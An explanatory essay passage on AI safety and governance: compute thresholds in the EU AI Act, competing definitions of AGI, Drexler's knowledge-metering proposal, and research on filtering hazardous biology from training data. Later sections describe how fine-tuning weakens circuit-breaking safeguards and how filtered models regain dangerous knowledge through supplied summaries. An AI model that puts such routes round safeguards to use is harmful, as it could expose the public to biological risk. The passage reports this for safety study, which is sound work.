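Training computation measures the work put into a model, but not how much the model learned from it. If two models reach the same competence, the better learner probably needed less computation, so the presumption may apply only to the worse learner. Chollet's measure would rank the better learner higher.

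A fast learner could stay far below the limit of 10²⁵ operations. Byrnes guesses that a couple of weeks might be enough to train one. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ in two weeks, so a developer would need more than 80,000 such cards to reach the limit in that time. The Act's introductory text describes the total as including computation used to improve a model before deployment, so what a system learns after its release might not count.

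The definition probably doesn't cover the machine in the morning either, because it cannot yet perform any task competently. A lawyer could argue that it is "capable" of medicine if a day's study is allowed, but the exception for research would still apply while the machine stayed in the laboratory. It would more clearly meet the definition once it had learned several subjects and its makers had put it on the market. The European Commission could then add it to the most capable group even if its training had used little computation. In deciding this, the Commission may consider, among other things, a model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The Act therefore recognises learning capacity only in systems that already count as general-purpose models.

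### How the definition changes the verdict

People disagree even more about the term "AGI" than about general-purpose models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It applies several kinds of definition to the same evidence, from 2024 and 2025:

| What the definition looks at | Does it support the claim? |
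|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place on a scale of capability levels | No |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | No |
| Ability to replace human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |

A sixth position rejects the demand for a yes-or-no answer. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others might reach different verdicts. New evidence could also change the verdicts. The paper's evidence on skill acquisition includes the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, which Claude Opus 5 has since far surpassed.

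Small changes in wording can change a forecast considerably. The same paper cites surveys in which experts expected machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect an even chance of full automation of *labour* until 2116, 69 years later.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, and who can check or change it. These questions are also worth asking about AI companies, because they write the thresholds for their own models. But both companies' thresholds describe particular abilities, so people can apply them without agreeing on what AGI is.

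### Drexler's metered learner

Another way to make a system safer is to keep dangerous knowledge from it. Drexler proposed this in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) for a future in which AI systems can build better AI systems but nobody understands their contents.

Engineers would have one of these systems rewrite an AI to be as small as possible while still passing tests of how well it learns. They would measure size by *minimum description length* (MDL), a practical relative of algorithmic complexity. The rewriting would tend to remove stored facts, which take up space and can be taught again later, and keep the ability to learn. For example, it would remove vocabulary, which the learner could not recover by guessing because it would have no way to know whether the words should be Chinese, English or Klingon. The result would be close to a system that learns from scratch.

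The engineers would then control and record everything the learner was taught, which Drexler calls *knowledge metering*. One copy might learn to design aircraft without being taught about politics. Engineers could shrink it again after teaching it, to remove its ability to learn, or return it to the same saved state before each task so that it carried nothing over from earlier ones. Several specialized copies could work together on larger problems.

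In his plan, Drexler accepts that the machine learns very fast. He tries to defeat the learning argument by challenging its next premise, that the machine will have access to material on dangerous subjects.

The main difficulty is that a good learner can work out things nobody told it. Drexler thinks engineers could sometimes set clear limits on what it could infer, but that this would be extraordinarily hard if it were taught everyday information about the world. He also expects even the smallest learner to keep some knowledge of subjects like mathematics and computer science, which depend less on particular facts than chemistry or history does. Metering knowledge might therefore prevent biological attacks better than computer attacks, though a computer attacker would still need details of the target's software. Drexler also warns that people could combine specialist systems that are safe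 individually into a dangerous one.

### Removing hazardous biology from training data

O'Brien and colleagues used a simpler way to withhold knowledge from real language models: they removed documents about potentially dangerous biology before training. Merullo and colleagues instead edited memorized facts out of a model after training.

The filter searched each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two of them, a small language model could then judge whether it was about the unwanted subject. More than 90 percent of documents didn't need this second check, so filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the main model. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document with at least two listed words, about 8 percent of the main training data.

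Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion words and pieces of words, filtering the data for some models but not others. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the biology questions when the test did not show the answer options together. They showed no clear loss in other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million words and pieces of words, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened one of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

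This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than merely failing to show it. But 300 million is only about 1/1,800 of the amount the models originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is not very large in absolute terms. They think attackers may find good training material harder to get than computing power. The documents and tests O'Brien and colleagues used cost their creators over $200,000, and dangerous material might be harder to produce.

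The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge if someone put it in their input. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when they could read the relevant summary. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the summaries.

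The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the summary, so they mostly tested reading. The results do not show that the models could have learned enough from a textbook to plan a complicated experiment. O'Brien and colleagues also note that someone who can search for dangerous information may not need a model to read it for them.

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. Other researchers removed abusive and other harmful text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to answer a technical question, but not to become abusive.

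### Why ignorance protects less as learning improves

Filtering protects people only until the model learns what was filtered out. Training O'Brien and colleagues' models on 24,453 documents twice did not fully undo the filtering. A system that learned ten times as much from each document would reach the same point with about 2,400. The machine in the disputed case, which learns medicine from a shelf of textbooks, might need only a few books.

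Better learners may also infer more of what their developers left out of the training data. Leaving knowledge out therefore gives less protection the better a system learns, unless people can control what it reads, which they cannot do once anyone can download its weights. Some knowledge may still be hard to get because nobody has written it down, such as the practical tricks of laboratory work.

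A company that runs a model on its own computers has more control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter the training data, then give the model access to sensitive biology only when it is working for a trusted user. This would work for a frozen model, but a model that kept learning could retain what it read for a trusted researcher and use it in a later conversation with a stranger. The company would have to restore the model's earlier state after each session, as Drexler proposed.
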